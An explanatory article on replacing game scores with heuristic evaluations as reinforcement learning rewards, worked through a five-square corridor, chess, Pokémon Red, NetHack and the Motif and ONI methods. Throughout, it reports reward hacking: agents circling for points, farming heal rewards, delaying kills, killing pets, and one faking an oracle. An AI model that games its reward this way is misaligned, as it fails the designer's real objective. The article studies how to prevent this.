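# Heuristic state evaluation in place of the game score as a reinforcement learning reward, and what can go wrong

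## What are a game score, a reward and a heuristic evaluation?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Researchers have long developed the method on games because a computer can easily play a game thousands of times, and most games have a result, and often a running score, that a designer can use as the reward. But the result may come only at the end of a long game, and the score may measure the wrong thing. Designers therefore sometimes use a heuristic state evaluation as the reward instead. This is a formula or a trained model that takes the current situation and estimates how good it is. The best-known one in chess adds up the pieces each side has left.

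### The vocabulary, in one small game

In a simple example game, the player moves a piece along a corridor of five squares, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. The piece starts on square 2 and moves one square left or right each turn (a step into the left wall leaves it where it is). The player wins by reaching the door on square 5. Square 1 holds a coin. Each time the piece steps onto square 1, a counter on the screen goes up by one, and a new coin appears once the piece has left. The game ends when the piece reaches the door or after twenty moves, whichever comes first.

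The *agent* is the program that chooses the moves. A *state* is a description of the situation complete enough to determine what can happen next. Here, it consists of the square the piece stands on and the number of moves left. An *observation* is the part of the state the agent receives. If the agent receives the whole corridor and the move count, state and observation are the same. If it detects only a wall or a door directly beside the piece, squares 2 and 3 produce the same observation, and the agent has to move without knowing which of them it is on. An *action* is a step left or right, and a *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, such as "always go right" or "toss a coin". The policy of a modern game-playing agent is usually a neural network with a very large number of adjustable weights, and learning means adjusting them.

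After every action the agent receives a *reward*, a single number. Suppose the designer sets it to 1 for reaching the door and 0 for everything else. That is a *sparse* reward, since it arrives rarely, whereas a *dense* reward arrives at most steps. What the agent learns to maximise is the *return*, the sum of rewards over one complete play of the game (an *episode*), with later rewards counting for less:

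G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. An agent following the policy "always go right" reaches the door on the third move and collects rewards of 0, 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, its return is 0.9² = 0.81. An agent that arrives on the fifth move gets a return of 0.9⁴, about 0.66. With γ = 1, both returns would be 1.

The *value function* gives the expected return from a state under a particular policy. For "always go right", with enough moves left, the values are 1 on square 4, 0.9 on square 3, 0.81 on square 2 and 0.729 on square 1. Stepping onto square 4 earns no reward, but the square has a high value because the door is one step away. Value also depends on the policy, so every square has a value of 0 for an agent that always goes left. Most reinforcement learning algorithms estimate such values from experience and shift the policy towards actions that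 lead to higher ones.

### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

The *true objective* is what the designer wants, which in the corridor is for the piece to get through the door. It can be expressed as a number, J, which could be the share of games in which the piece gets through. The *game score* is the points the game displays, here the coin counter. The *reward* is the number the designer feeds into training, and it can differ from both the true objective and the game score. A *heuristic*, written h, is an estimate of how good a situation is, computed from what can be observed. In the corridor, h could be the square number divided by 5, which gives higher values to squares nearer the door.

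Even in this five-square corridor, a high score or heuristic value doesn't always mean that the agent is close to winning. If the designer uses the coin counter as the reward, an agent that shuttles between squares 1 and 2 collects ten coins in its twenty moves, while one that leaves in time to reach the door collects eight at most. The policy with the highest score therefore never wins a game. The heuristic does better because it ranks the squares correctly, but only as long as the corridor stays as described. If the door is locked and the key is on square 1, h is 0.8 for a piece on square 4 without the key, which is seven moves from winning, but only 0.2 for a piece on square 1 that has just picked up the key, which is four moves from winning.

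Any reward that stands in for the true objective is a *proxy reward*. Like the heuristic, the game's own score can be a proxy, as the coin counter suggests. The standard practical example is the boat-racing game CoastRunners, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by the researchers Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. Most people take the point of the game to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress round the course. Clark and Amodei assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race, so they included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games.

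OpenAI's boat-racing agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its turns to hit them just as they reappeared. Its boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. On average it scored 20 percent higher than human players, without finishing the course. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means getting high proxy reward from behaviour that fails the true objective. A later retelling by DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a *shaping reward*, an extra reward that a designer adds to speed up learning, but in OpenAI's first-hand account the points are the game's own. On that account, the case gives more reason to be wary of game scores, because the game's makers had presumably designed this one for human players and nobody had added anything to it.

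The circling depended on the course as well as the score. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about unexpected behaviour in AI systems, argues that a slightly different layout of targets, or a course without a lagoon, would probably have led to a different policy. One therefore has to judge the reward together with the environment.

The same collection includes a case where the designers had little choice but to use the score. NetHack is a 1987 dungeon game whose final goal is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carry it back to the surface. Agents manage this so rarely that they can't learn from a reward for it alone. Designers commonly use the game score instead, which rewards killing monsters, collecting gold and descending. In a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and killed monsters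 there. So a designer who considers replacing the score with a heuristic is often choosing between two proxies and has to judge which will go wrong less badly.

### Material count, the standard heuristic

Chess has no running score. The true objective is to win, and the obvious reward is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, given at the end of the game. To judge a position mid-game, players count material, with a queen worth 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, and subtract the opponent's total from their own. A side with a queen, a rook and five pawns (19 points) is one point ahead of a side with two rooks, a bishop and five pawns (18 points).

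Teachers still start from this count. *Chess*, a page of course notes from the University of Vermont (Cafiero, 2026), gives these weights and then lists some of what they leave out: undefended pieces, pieces under attack, how freely the pieces can move, and how exposed the king is. A player can be a rook ahead and still be about to be checkmated. *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (Liu, Che and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *scoreboard trap* for a pair of positions in which the one with the higher current score leads to the worse result.

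The idea of programming such an estimate is about as old as the electronic computer. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, pointed out that a perfect evaluation would need only three values (won, drawn, lost), and that a machine equipped with one would need to look only a single move ahead. Computing it for chess by brute force would mean following some 10¹²⁰ lines of play, so he proposed an approximation, which in compact form reads:

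f = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1ΔM + …

Each Δ means White's number minus Black's. The letters from K to P stand for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns; D, S and I stand for doubled, backward and isolated pawns; and M stands for the legal moves a side has. The king's weight of 200 is simply large enough to outweigh everything else. Shannon called the last two coefficients rough estimates and wrote that such principles are only statistically valid and that probably every one has counterexamples. Arthur Samuel's 1959 paper *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* described a program that adjusted most of the weights in its own formula as it played. Several of his early attempts at learning failed because the program lacked what he termed a sense of direction. When every path from a position eventually led to a win, it had no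 reason to take a shorter one. To address this, he reduced each score slightly for every move of look-ahead, which is a form of discounting.

### Three jobs for a heuristic

Shannon meant his formula for judging the positions where a search stops. The program tries its own moves, the opponent's replies and so on to some depth, applies the heuristic to the positions it reaches there, and works backwards, assuming that each side picks what is best for itself. In Shannon's illustration, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, which makes nine positions to evaluate. Black will choose the reply that is worst for White, so each White move is worth the lowest score among Black's three replies. The moves are worth +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the one worth +1.

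An error in the piece count does limited damage when a program searches for its move. The error matters only if it changes which move ranks first. The program searches again on its next turn, and a checkmate within reach of the search overrides the count. Searching further ahead helps too. If the program stops just after White's queen has taken Black's, the count puts White nine points ahead, although Black is about to recapture. Shannon proposed searching until the position is quiet and evaluating only there. Samuel observed more generally that the quality of the scoring formula matters less the further ahead the program looks.

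*Machine Learning State Evaluation in Prismata*, a 2019 workshop paper about an online strategy game, describes a program whose original heuristic summed the resource value of each player's units and ignored how the units related to one another. The developers replaced the sum with a playout, in which a simple scripted player plays both sides to the end of the game and the side that wins is rated as better. A playout took about 100 times as long, so the program could examine far fewer positions, but it still won more than 65 percent of games with the same search time. The paper also trains a neural network to predict the winner directly from a state. This network is a learned heuristic, and its accuracy depends on its training games.

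A heuristic can also add guidance to the true reward during training. The agent still receives 1 for reaching the door, plus something extra for apparent progress on the way. The sizes of the numbers then matter as well as their order, because the agent adds them up over the whole episode. Suppose the corridor's designer adds half a point for every step to the right and deducts nothing for a step to the left. Without discounting, walking straight to the door gives a total of 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5. Pacing back and forth and going through the door on the nineteenth move allows eleven steps to the right, for a total of 6.5. The agent eventually leaves because the total still includes the true reward, but without the twenty-move limit, pacing forever would collect more reward than any route through the door.

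Dharna and colleagues describe StarCraft II battle scenarios whose designers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, including their shields. Some of those units regenerate their shields, and the agents learned to put off killing them, wait for the shields to recover and damage them again. DeepMind notes that shaping rewards can change the best policy unless they are potential-based, meaning that the extra reward is the discounted change in some fixed function of the state.

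In the remaining use, the heuristic replaces the true reward entirely. A chess agent rewarded only for the change in material at each move, not for the result, gains 9 points for capturing a queen even if the capture allows checkmate on the next move. Being checkmated loses it only the reward from captures it might have made later. A search program that evaluates positions with the same piece count would find the checkmate and avoid it. Replacing the reward also makes occasional errors systematic, because training over many games pushes the policy towards positions that the heuristic overrates, and the reward has no term for winning to counteract this.

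Samuel's program was closer to this arrangement than its use of search might suggest. Its move-by-move learning used no reward for winning. Samuel fixed the term for piece advantage by hand, and the program adjusted the other terms of the formula so that a position's score better matched the score found several moves deeper. Samuel recognised that the fixed term in effect helped define the program's task. He wrote that if its sign were reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, in which a player tries to lose pieces, and learning could only make it better at that.

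## Why train an agent on a heuristic instead of the score?

Designers mostly use a heuristic because the true reward gives the agent too little to learn from. In the five-square corridor, an agent that chooses each move by coin toss would need 18 moves on average to reach the door if the game had no move limit, so even an untrained agent wins many of its twenty-move games. In a corridor of 100 squares, the average would be 9,898 moves. If the designer stopped those games after 200 moves, the untrained agent would practically never reach the door. Its return would be 0 whatever it did, so it could not tell a better move from a worse one. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) explains that a reward of 1 for solving the task and 0 for anything else is easy to define and accurate, but hard to optimise, because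 almost no small change in the policy changes the return.

A late reward is hard to learn from even when the agent gets it, because thousands of actions may have come before it and the agent has to work out which of them helped. Discounting makes this harder. *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (Pleines, Addis and colleagues, 2025) used a discount factor of 0.997, so a reward 3,000 steps away counted for about 1/8,000 of its face value (0.997³⁰⁰⁰). A discount factor of 1 would avoid this shrinkage, but the agent would still have to detect the effect of one early action among the random effects of thousands of later ones.

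Some games also have no score worth using. Pokémon Red doesn't display a score. NetHack does, but a high score doesn't necessarily mean the agent is closer to fetching the amulet. In the scoreboard traps that Liu and colleagues describe, the wrong position has the higher score.

### The hand-built reward for Pokémon Red

Pokémon Red is a 1996 role-playing game for the Game Boy. The player explores a large map, catches creatures called Pokémon and uses them in turn-based fights, and the main hurdles are the leaders of a series of "gyms". Pleines and colleagues trained agents on roughly the first fifth of the game, up to the end of Cerulean City, where the second gym is. At each step the agent presses one of seven buttons. Its reward is the sum of four terms:

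- **Events:** +2 for each completed event, such as winning a fight against a trainer or finishing a step of the story.
- **Navigation:** +0.005 for each map coordinate the agent has not yet visited in that episode.
- **Healing:** 2.5 × Σ (HP after − HP before) / maximum HP, summed over the agent's Pokémon whenever their hit points (HP) rise.
- **Levels:** 0.5 × min(L, (L − 22)/4 + 22), where L is the sum of the levels of the agent's Pokémon. Above 22, each further level counts for only a quarter as much, which is meant to discourage endless fights against wild Pokémon.

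Pleines and colleagues trained each version of the agent five times and compared it with 30 playthroughs by skilled humans. The table gives averages at each version's best point in training. Brock is the first gym leader. Agents start with the Pokémon Squirtle unless otherwise noted.

| Player | Milestones reached (of 7) | Beat Brock | Reached Cerulean City | Heals per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
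| Skilled humans | 7.00 | 100% | 100% | 23 |
| Agent with all four terms | 4.19 | 99% | 85% | 13 |
| Without the level term | 4.60 | 95% | 79% | 12 |
| Without the healing term | 3.94 | 99% | 91% | 1 |
| Navigation term × 10 | 1.04 | 4% | 0% | 0 |
| Without the navigation term | 0.00 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| All four terms, starting with Bulbasaur | 2.89 | 95% | 0% | 399 |

The navigation term shows most clearly why a dense reward helps. Without it, the agent visited about 35 coordinates and made no progress. With that term weighted ten times as heavily, the agent did almost nothing but explore, avoiding fights and menus because they took steps it could have used to reach new coordinates.

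The healing term went wrong in a different way. Restoring one Pokémon from zero to full health earns 2.5, more than the 2 for an event, and losing health carries no penalty. The corridor reward had the same flaw, since it rewarded steps to the right without penalizing steps to the left. The agent that started with Bulbasaur exploited this in a cave called Mt. Moon. Bulbasaur and the wild Zubats there both have a move that drains health from the opponent, so they could keep draining each other almost indefinitely while the agent collected a reward for each recovery. Shortly before Bulbasaur fainted, the agent went to a Pokémon Center, which restores health, and collected another reward. In three other set-ups, at least one run in five settled on fighting wild Pokémon near the starting town and going home to be healed by the player's mother.

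Deleting the term had mixed results. It got 26 percent of the Bulbasaur agents to Cerulean City, which none had reached before. But the Squirtle agents stopped using Pokémon Centers, where the player restarts after a defeat, so they now had to walk back from the starting town. Slightly more of them reached Cerulean City, but the share that beat its gym leader fell from 27 to 7 percent. The level term, by contrast, may not have been needed. Agents trained without it reached the most milestones on average, and their strongest Pokémon still reached about level 27. However, with five runs per version and large differences between runs, the improvement could easily be chance.

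Even this dense reward did not solve the problem of crediting early actions. In one version the agent chose its first Pokémon itself, and it consistently took Charmander, although Squirtle is much better against Brock. Charmander is one step closer than Squirtle and two steps closer than Bulbasaur, and the agent gets a reward as soon as it picks one. At a discount factor of 0.997, a one-step delay reduces the value of an event reward of 2 by 0.006. The reward for beating Brock, more than 3,000 steps away, is worth less than 0.00025 at the moment of choice, so saving one step adds more to the agent's discounted return than beating the first gym does.

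Later work still needs such rewards. *PokeRL* (Mudireddy and Patibandla, 2026) still describes training on Pokémon Red as brittle, with agents that often repeat actions, open menus over and over or wander about. It adds mechanisms to counter loops and another dense, layered reward, and its agents have the more modest tasks of leaving the house, reaching the tall grass and winning the first fight against a rival.

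### The objection: reward what you want, not how to get it

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, advise against rewards of this kind. They say designers should use the reward to tell the agent what to achieve, not how to achieve it. In one of their examples, a chess agent rewarded for taking pieces might take them even if it loses the game as a result. The Bulbasaur agent similarly pursued healing at the expense of winning.

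Sutton and Barto don't want designers to throw their knowledge away. They would put it into the agent's initial policy or its initial value function. Suppose the agent estimates the value of a state s as

v̂(s, w) = wᵀx(s) + v₀(s)

Here x(s) is a list of numbers describing the state, w is a list of weights that the agent learns, and v₀ is the designer's heuristic. If all the weights start at zero, the agent's first estimates equal the heuristic's. The rewards it receives then change the weights and correct the estimates. In the corridor with the locked door, such an agent would first head for square 4, because the heuristic rates it highly. It would earn nothing there, so its estimate for the square would fall, giving it a reason to try something else. An agent rewarded for being on square 4 would keep collecting that reward and get no signal that the heuristic was wrong.

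However, this arrangement depends on the agent occasionally receiving the true reward. Sutton and Barto note that a good first guess isn't guaranteed to speed up learning. If the agent never reaches the door, it learns from experience only that every square earns nothing. With a discount factor below 1, its estimates will then tend to fall towards zero, erasing the designer's hint before it helps.

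Sutton and Barto also describe a case that fits their rule badly, in which researchers trained a simulated glider to climb in rising air. The researchers wanted the glider to gain altitude by the end of the flight, but rewarding it for that gain did not produce successful learning. They got the best results from a reward at every time step that combined the vertical speed and vertical acceleration of the wind.

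### Limited agents can do better with a different reward

Barto also co-wrote a reply to the rule, *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009), which starts from an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favours animals that reproduce, but hunger, thirst or curiosity drives an animal from hour to hour. These drives work as rewards because they steer a creature of limited foresight towards things that helped its ancestors reproduce. The designer of an artificial agent could likewise look for the reward that produces the best behaviour, whether or not it resembles the designer's own goal.

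They call this the optimal reward. Let A be a particular learning agent, with all its limitations, and M an environment drawn from the range in which it has to perform. Let R be the set of rewards the designer is considering, and J(h) the true objective, measured on the agent's complete history h. Then

r* = arg max over r in R of E[ J(h) ], where h is the history A produces in M while learning from r.

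The designer uses J, the true objective, to choose among the rewards in R, and the agent receives J only if the designer picks it as the reward. If R includes J, the chosen reward r* can't do worse than J, because the designer could have picked J instead. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) argues that another reward can often do strictly better than J when the agent is bounded, for example because it can plan only a few steps ahead or perceives only part of the state. The paper conjectures that no other reward does better than J for an unbounded agent.

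In one of their experiments, a simulated bird looks for worms on a nine-square grid divided by walls into three dead-end corridors. There is one worm at the end of a corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two. The true objective is the number of worms eaten per step. The bird perceives only its own location, whether it is hungry and whether it is on the same square as the worm. Its planning depth is unlimited, but its model treats these observations as the complete state, so it can't keep track of which corridors it has already searched.

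Sorg and colleagues compared the obvious reward, 1 for eating a worm, with the best one they could find in a simple family of rewards:

r = 0.147 × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + 0.989 × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. The second term is largest for actions the bird hasn't taken for a long time. With the obvious reward, the bird ate 0.0000086 worms per step, which comes to about two worms in 200,000 steps. A bird moving at random ate about 1,200 in the same time. With the second reward the bird ate about 14,900, and an agent that could remember where it had searched ate about 23,000.

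The obvious reward probably did worse than chance because the bird kept returning to where it had last found a worm, and a new worm never appears there until the bird has eaten one somewhere else. Most of the second reward makes the bird tour the corridors and does not depend on worms. A bird with a better memory would do roughly the same without that reward.

Another experiment by Sorg and colleagues also suggests that the advantage comes from the agent's limits. This time the bird could see the worm, which was up to eight steps away, but could only plan a fixed number of steps ahead. When the bird couldn't plan at all, it acted at random, so the reward made no difference. When it could plan eight or more steps ahead, no other reward could improve on the obvious one. Between these depths, a better reward helped a great deal, in some cases as much as planning at least two steps further ahead.

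Sorg and colleagues also tried a real heuristic on Acrobot, a standard test problem in which a two-part arm hangs from a fixed joint and the agent has to swing its tip above a line as quickly as possible. They let the reward depend on the height of the tip, h, which runs from −1 to 1, with the line at 0.5. The best reward they found was about −0.1 + h at every step, and it beat the usual penalty of 1 per step at all but the coarsest setting of the agent's value estimates. But an agent that could hold the tip steady just below the line would earn positive reward indefinitely by never finishing. The learner in the experiment evidently didn't manage this. A reward that suits a weak learner may be a bad one for a stronger learner, so a designer who improves the agent should test the reward again.

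Singh and colleagues show that such rewards may need precise tuning. Their agent lived on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The true objective counted only the steps on which the agent was not hungry, but the agent couldn't eat while it was thirsty. They tried 3,240 rewards, over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. All the rewards that beat the best food-only reward included a penalty for thirst, although thirst was not part of the objective. The best penalty was 0.04, and only a narrow range around it worked well. Some rewards gave drinking so much weight that the agent didn't eat often enough.

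That search takes a lot of computation, and it requires measuring the true objective over many complete runs, which many designers have no way to do. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues call the earlier results "weak mitigation" because they establish only that helpful rewards exist. The optimal reward problem shows that the true objective is not always the best reward to train on, but the rewards that did better were selected by testing them against that objective. It therefore doesn't support using a hand-built reward just because it seems sensible to its designer.

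### Motif: a reward learned from a language model's preferences

A designer can use a language model's judgement instead of writing a heuristic by hand. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023), an influential early example, used Llama 2 to judge events in NetHack. On 10 to 20 percent of its screens, the game shows a short message about what just happened, such as "The door opens." or "You kill the newt!" Llama 2 only compared these messages, which is easier than choosing moves. It never played the game or saw the map.

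Klissarov and colleagues collected about ten million observations from agents at different stages of training. They drew 500,000 pairs from these and prompted the largest version of Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, to choose which message in each pair was the better sign of progress, or to answer that neither was. In one case, the model chose a message about a staircase and a helmet over one reading "It's solid stone", and its explanation was that stairs lead further into the dungeon.

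They then trained a small neural network to give each message a number, r(m), that agreed with these preferences. The network's probability of preferring message a to message b is

P(a ≻ b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

and training minimises the average over all pairs of

- −log P(a ≻ b) if Llama 2 chose a,
- −log P(b ≻ a) if it chose b,
- −½ [log P(a ≻ b) + log P(b ≻ a)] if it chose neither.

If the network gives the preferred message 1 and the other −1, P is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the numbers are swapped, the loss is 2.13, so training raises the preferred message's number relative to the other's. When Llama 2's output favors neither message, the loss is smallest if both get the same number.

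The agent doesn't receive r(m) directly. Klissarov and colleagues first rescale the numbers and set those below the median to zero, because the preferences of an imperfect model are noisy. They divide what remains by a power of N(m), the number of times the message has appeared in the episode:

reward = r(m) / N(m)³ if r(m) is at or above the threshold, otherwise 0

The second appearance of a message thus earns an eighth of the first reward, and the third earns a twenty-seventh. Even if the message kept appearing forever, the total could not exceed about 1.2 times the first reward. With a correction like this, Bulbasaur's endless fight would have earned almost no further reward. In NetHack, agents trained without the correction got stuck in loops, pursuing armour and weapons that Llama 2 rated highly but that the agents had no action for using.

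An agent trained only on this reward got a higher game score than one trained on the game score itself, and training on both raised the score further. Klissarov and colleagues found that the combination worked best when the two rewards had similar weights. As they gave the game score more weight, the agent's performance tended to fall, until it was no better than that of the agent trained on the game score alone.

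The agents' behaviour helps to explain this. The score gives points for reaching new dungeon levels and for gold, so the agent trained on it hurried downwards and met monsters it was too weak to fight. The Motif agent killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer. The agent trained on the score got points for killing its own pet and did so in 99 percent of games, compared with 33 percent for the Motif agent.

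Klissarov and colleagues suggest a more general reason. Opening a door has little value in itself, but it often leads to new rooms, gold and stairs. Llama 2 has already learned this from text, so the reward arrives when the agent opens the door, not hundreds of steps later. The reward thus resembles a value function, which also accounts for what is likely to come later, and the agent no longer has to discover by trial and error that doors are useful. This probably explains much of the effect, although no experiment in the paper isolates it. A version that gave every message the same reward of 1 performed far worse than Motif, so the preferences seem to contribute something beyond rewarding new messages.

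The result is also a little less surprising than it sounds. The standard instructions told Llama 2 to prefer play that raises the score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down stairs. When Klissarov and colleagues left this hint out, agents did worse, though still well. The observations also came from agents that had trained on the score for a billion steps. The method therefore still relied on the score, even though the learned reward could replace it in training the final agent. The learned reward was also open to exploitation. On a task that combined it with a reward for finding an oracle, the agent learned to hallucinate the oracle instead of finding it.

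Zheng and colleagues set out to remove the dependence on earlier data. They point out that collecting varied observations usually requires an agent that already has a workable reward, which is what the designer lacks. Their system, ONI, learns the reward and the policy at the same time. While the agent plays, a language model on a separate computer labels some of the messages the agent encounters, and a small network learns from these labels to judge the rest. The language model processes at most about 0.04 percent of the observations. The best version matched Motif on three of four NetHack tasks and came fairly close on the fourth, without the earlier data or the billion extra steps needed to collect it.

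Zheng and colleagues' results also suggest that a crude judgement is often enough. Labelling single messages as helpful or unhelpful worked about as well as Motif's comparison of pairs. When they ran Motif itself with the newer Llama 3.1, the model with 8 billion parameters did about as well as the one with 70 billion on the two tasks they checked, whereas Klissarov and colleagues had found clear gains from larger versions of Llama 2. A much simpler reward, based on how similar the words in a message were to those in a written goal, with a bonus for variety within the episode, did nearly as well. This is evidence against the idea that the language model's knowledge is what counts. But Zheng and colleagues think the early part of NetHack may be too easy to reveal differences between the methods, because the same few messages keep coming up. They then tested two opposite goals, collecting gold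 without killing monsters and killing monsters without collecting gold. The word-matching reward produced nearly identical agents for both goals, while the language model's labels produced one agent that concentrated on gold and another on fighting.

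## What does an agent maximise once the heuristic is its reward?

A heuristic assigns one number to each situation, while the agent maximises the sum of its rewards over a whole episode. The designer therefore has to choose the reward for each move, which could be the heuristic's value, the change in that value, or only the increases. This choice can reverse the agent's behaviour even when the heuristic stays the same.

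In the five-square corridor, let h be the square number divided by 5, with no reward for reaching the door and a discount factor of 0.9. Starting from square 2, one policy walks straight to the door in three moves. Another walks to square 4 and then paces between squares 3 and 4 until the twenty moves run out. In the table, s is the state before a move and s′ the state after it.

| Reward for each move | Return for walking to the door | Return for pacing |
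|---|---|---|
| h(s′) | 2.13 | 6.10 |
| γh(s′) − h(s), final position keeps its h | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| γh(s′) − h(s), h set to 0 once the game is over | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| h(s′) − h(s) | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| h(s′) − h(s) if positive, otherwise 0 | 0.54 | 1.03 |

### Rewarding the value of h at every move

If the agent receives h(s′) after each move, its return is

G = h(s₁) + γh(s₂) + γ²h(s₃) + …

The agent maximises the discounted time it spends in states the heuristic scores highly. Reaching the door ends the episode and stops the reward, so the agent gets a much higher return by pacing.

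Adding a reward for winning doesn't necessarily help. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 has a secure lead that h rates at 5. Keeping the lead forever is worth 5 + 5 × 0.99 + 5 × 0.99² + …, which comes to 5 / (1 − 0.99) = 500. If a win ends the game and earns 100 once, the agent loses by winning. Putting off the win for n moves gives a return of

500 − 400 × 0.99ⁿ

The agent's discounted return is 100 if it wins at once, 258 if it waits 50 moves and 446 if it waits 200. It has a reason to win immediately only if the win is worth more than 500. If the game has a move limit, the best plan is to win on the last possible move, which works only if the opponent hasn't recovered by then.

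By contrast, an agent that is behind does better by losing as fast as it can. If h is −5 at every move and a loss gives a reward of −100, playing on forever has a return of −500.

Both problems depend on where the designer sets the zero of h. Adding 5 to every value would not change how h ranks positions, but it would remove the losing agent's reason to give up. In a game with a fixed number of moves, the constant would add the same amount to every policy's return, so it would not change which policy is best. Where the agent can influence when the game ends, a constant rewards or penalises each extra move. The Acrobot reward that Sorg and colleagues found can reward extra moves in this way.

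### Rewarding the discounted change in h

Suppose the agent instead receives γh(s′) − h(s). Over three moves, the return is

[γh(s₁) − h(s₀)] + γ[γh(s₂) − h(s₁)] + γ²[γh(s₃) − h(s₂)] = γ³h(s₃) − h(s₀)

Every position between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, give the proof for a path of any length T, where the return is

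γᵀh(s_T) − h(s₀)

The agent can't change its starting position, so only the final position and the number of moves matter.

If the designer sets h to zero once the game is over, every policy that finishes the game has a return of −h(s₀). In the corridor, the return is −0.4 whether the agent walks to the door or paces until time runs out. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes that in a game that never ends, the last term goes to zero if γ is below 1 and h is bounded, so all policies again have the same return.

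This indifference is useful when the designer adds the same quantity to the true reward, because the best policies then stay the same, as Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Without a true reward, it gives the agent no reason to choose any policy over another, and small details of the set-up can then determine which one it chooses. Khabibullaev and Dandekar stop each episode after 324 steps and let the final position keep its heuristic value. With a discount factor of 0.99, about 4 percent of that value remains in the return. That amount is negligible next to a true reward, but without one it would be the only basis for preferring one policy to another.

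If the final position always keeps its heuristic value, the agent maximises γᵀh(s_T), so it seeks an ending that the heuristic scores highly. Suppose a chess agent uses material count as its heuristic, is 3 points ahead, and can give checkmate now. Checkmate would be worth 3, while a stalemate 40 moves later with a 9-point lead would be worth 9 × 0.99⁴⁰, or about 6, with a discount factor of 0.99. If the agent could reach that stalemate, it would choose the draw over the win. Discounting also makes it hurry towards a final position with a positive value and delay one with a negative value.

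### Rewarding the plain change in h

Many designers would leave out γ and simply reward the points gained on each move, h(s′) − h(s). If the agent doesn't discount, this is the same reward as before. If it does, the terms no longer cancel completely:

h(s′) − h(s) = [γh(s′) − h(s)] + (1 − γ)h(s′)

The part in square brackets telescopes. The rest is a small reward at every move for being in a state the heuristic rates highly, equal to 1 percent of h when γ is 0.99 and 10 percent in the corridor, where γ is 0.9. Pacing therefore returns −0.30 from the telescoping part plus a tenth of 6.10, for the total of 0.31 shown in the table.

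Rewarding the change in h is much less dangerous than rewarding h in full. The secure lead of 5 that was worth 500 now adds only 5 in total, so a win worth 100 easily outweighs it. But the agent still prefers early gains, even if it has to give them back. If it takes a queen now and loses its own 100 moves later, the material is level again, but the agent's return is 9 − 9 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 5.7. With the discounted change as the reward, the same exchange would return exactly zero.

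To fix this, the reward must use the same discount factor γ as the agent's update rule, as *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data* (2020) states. This doesn't always work in practice, because learning algorithms also respond to single rewards and to sums of rewards over short stretches.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar looked for the effect of such a mismatch. Their agent had to cross a small grid through the only opening in a wall, and could see only nearby squares. It received a reward for reaching the goal plus the discounted change in h, which was minus the length of the shortest remaining path, scaled to −1 at the start. Because h was negative, an agent that stood still at the start earned γ × (−1) − (−1) = 0.01 per step. This cancels in the discounted return, but adds up to 3.24 over 324 steps without discounting.

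In the version with the narrowest view, three of ten runs got stuck in loops and never learned the task, while all ten runs without the heuristic learned it. In the failed runs, an episode that ran out of time collected 2.51 to 2.77 in undiscounted reward, more than the 2.11 to 2.14 for an episode that reached the goal. This suggested that the reward for standing still was the cause, but when Khabibullaev and Dandekar raised h by 1, which turned that reward into a penalty, two of ten runs still never learned. The reward for standing still therefore doesn't explain these failures on its own, and their cause remains unknown.

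### Rewarding only the increases

A designer who wants to encourage progress may see no reason to penalise setbacks. The agent then receives h(s′) − h(s) when the change is positive and zero otherwise. Any loop in which h falls and rises again earns a positive total reward, because the agent is rewarded for the rise but not penalised for the fall. The half point for every step to the right in the corridor was a reward of this form.

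In the classic case, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent earned a reward whenever it got closer to the goal and lost nothing when it moved further off. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, earning reward on the part of each circle that approached the goal and receiving no penalty on the rest.

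Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) reduce the problem to a row of four positions with the goal beyond the last one. Every move loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and the designer adds 3 for each move in the right direction. One move forward and one back then earn (−1 + 3) − 1 = 1. Without discounting, the agent can repeat this indefinitely and eventually collect more than the 100 points at the goal. If a backward move also loses the 3 points that the forward move earned, the pair comes to 2 − 4 = −2, the same as two moves without the bonus. A single step in a loop may still earn something under such a scheme. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the guarantee for complete loops, none of which is profitable relative to the original objective.

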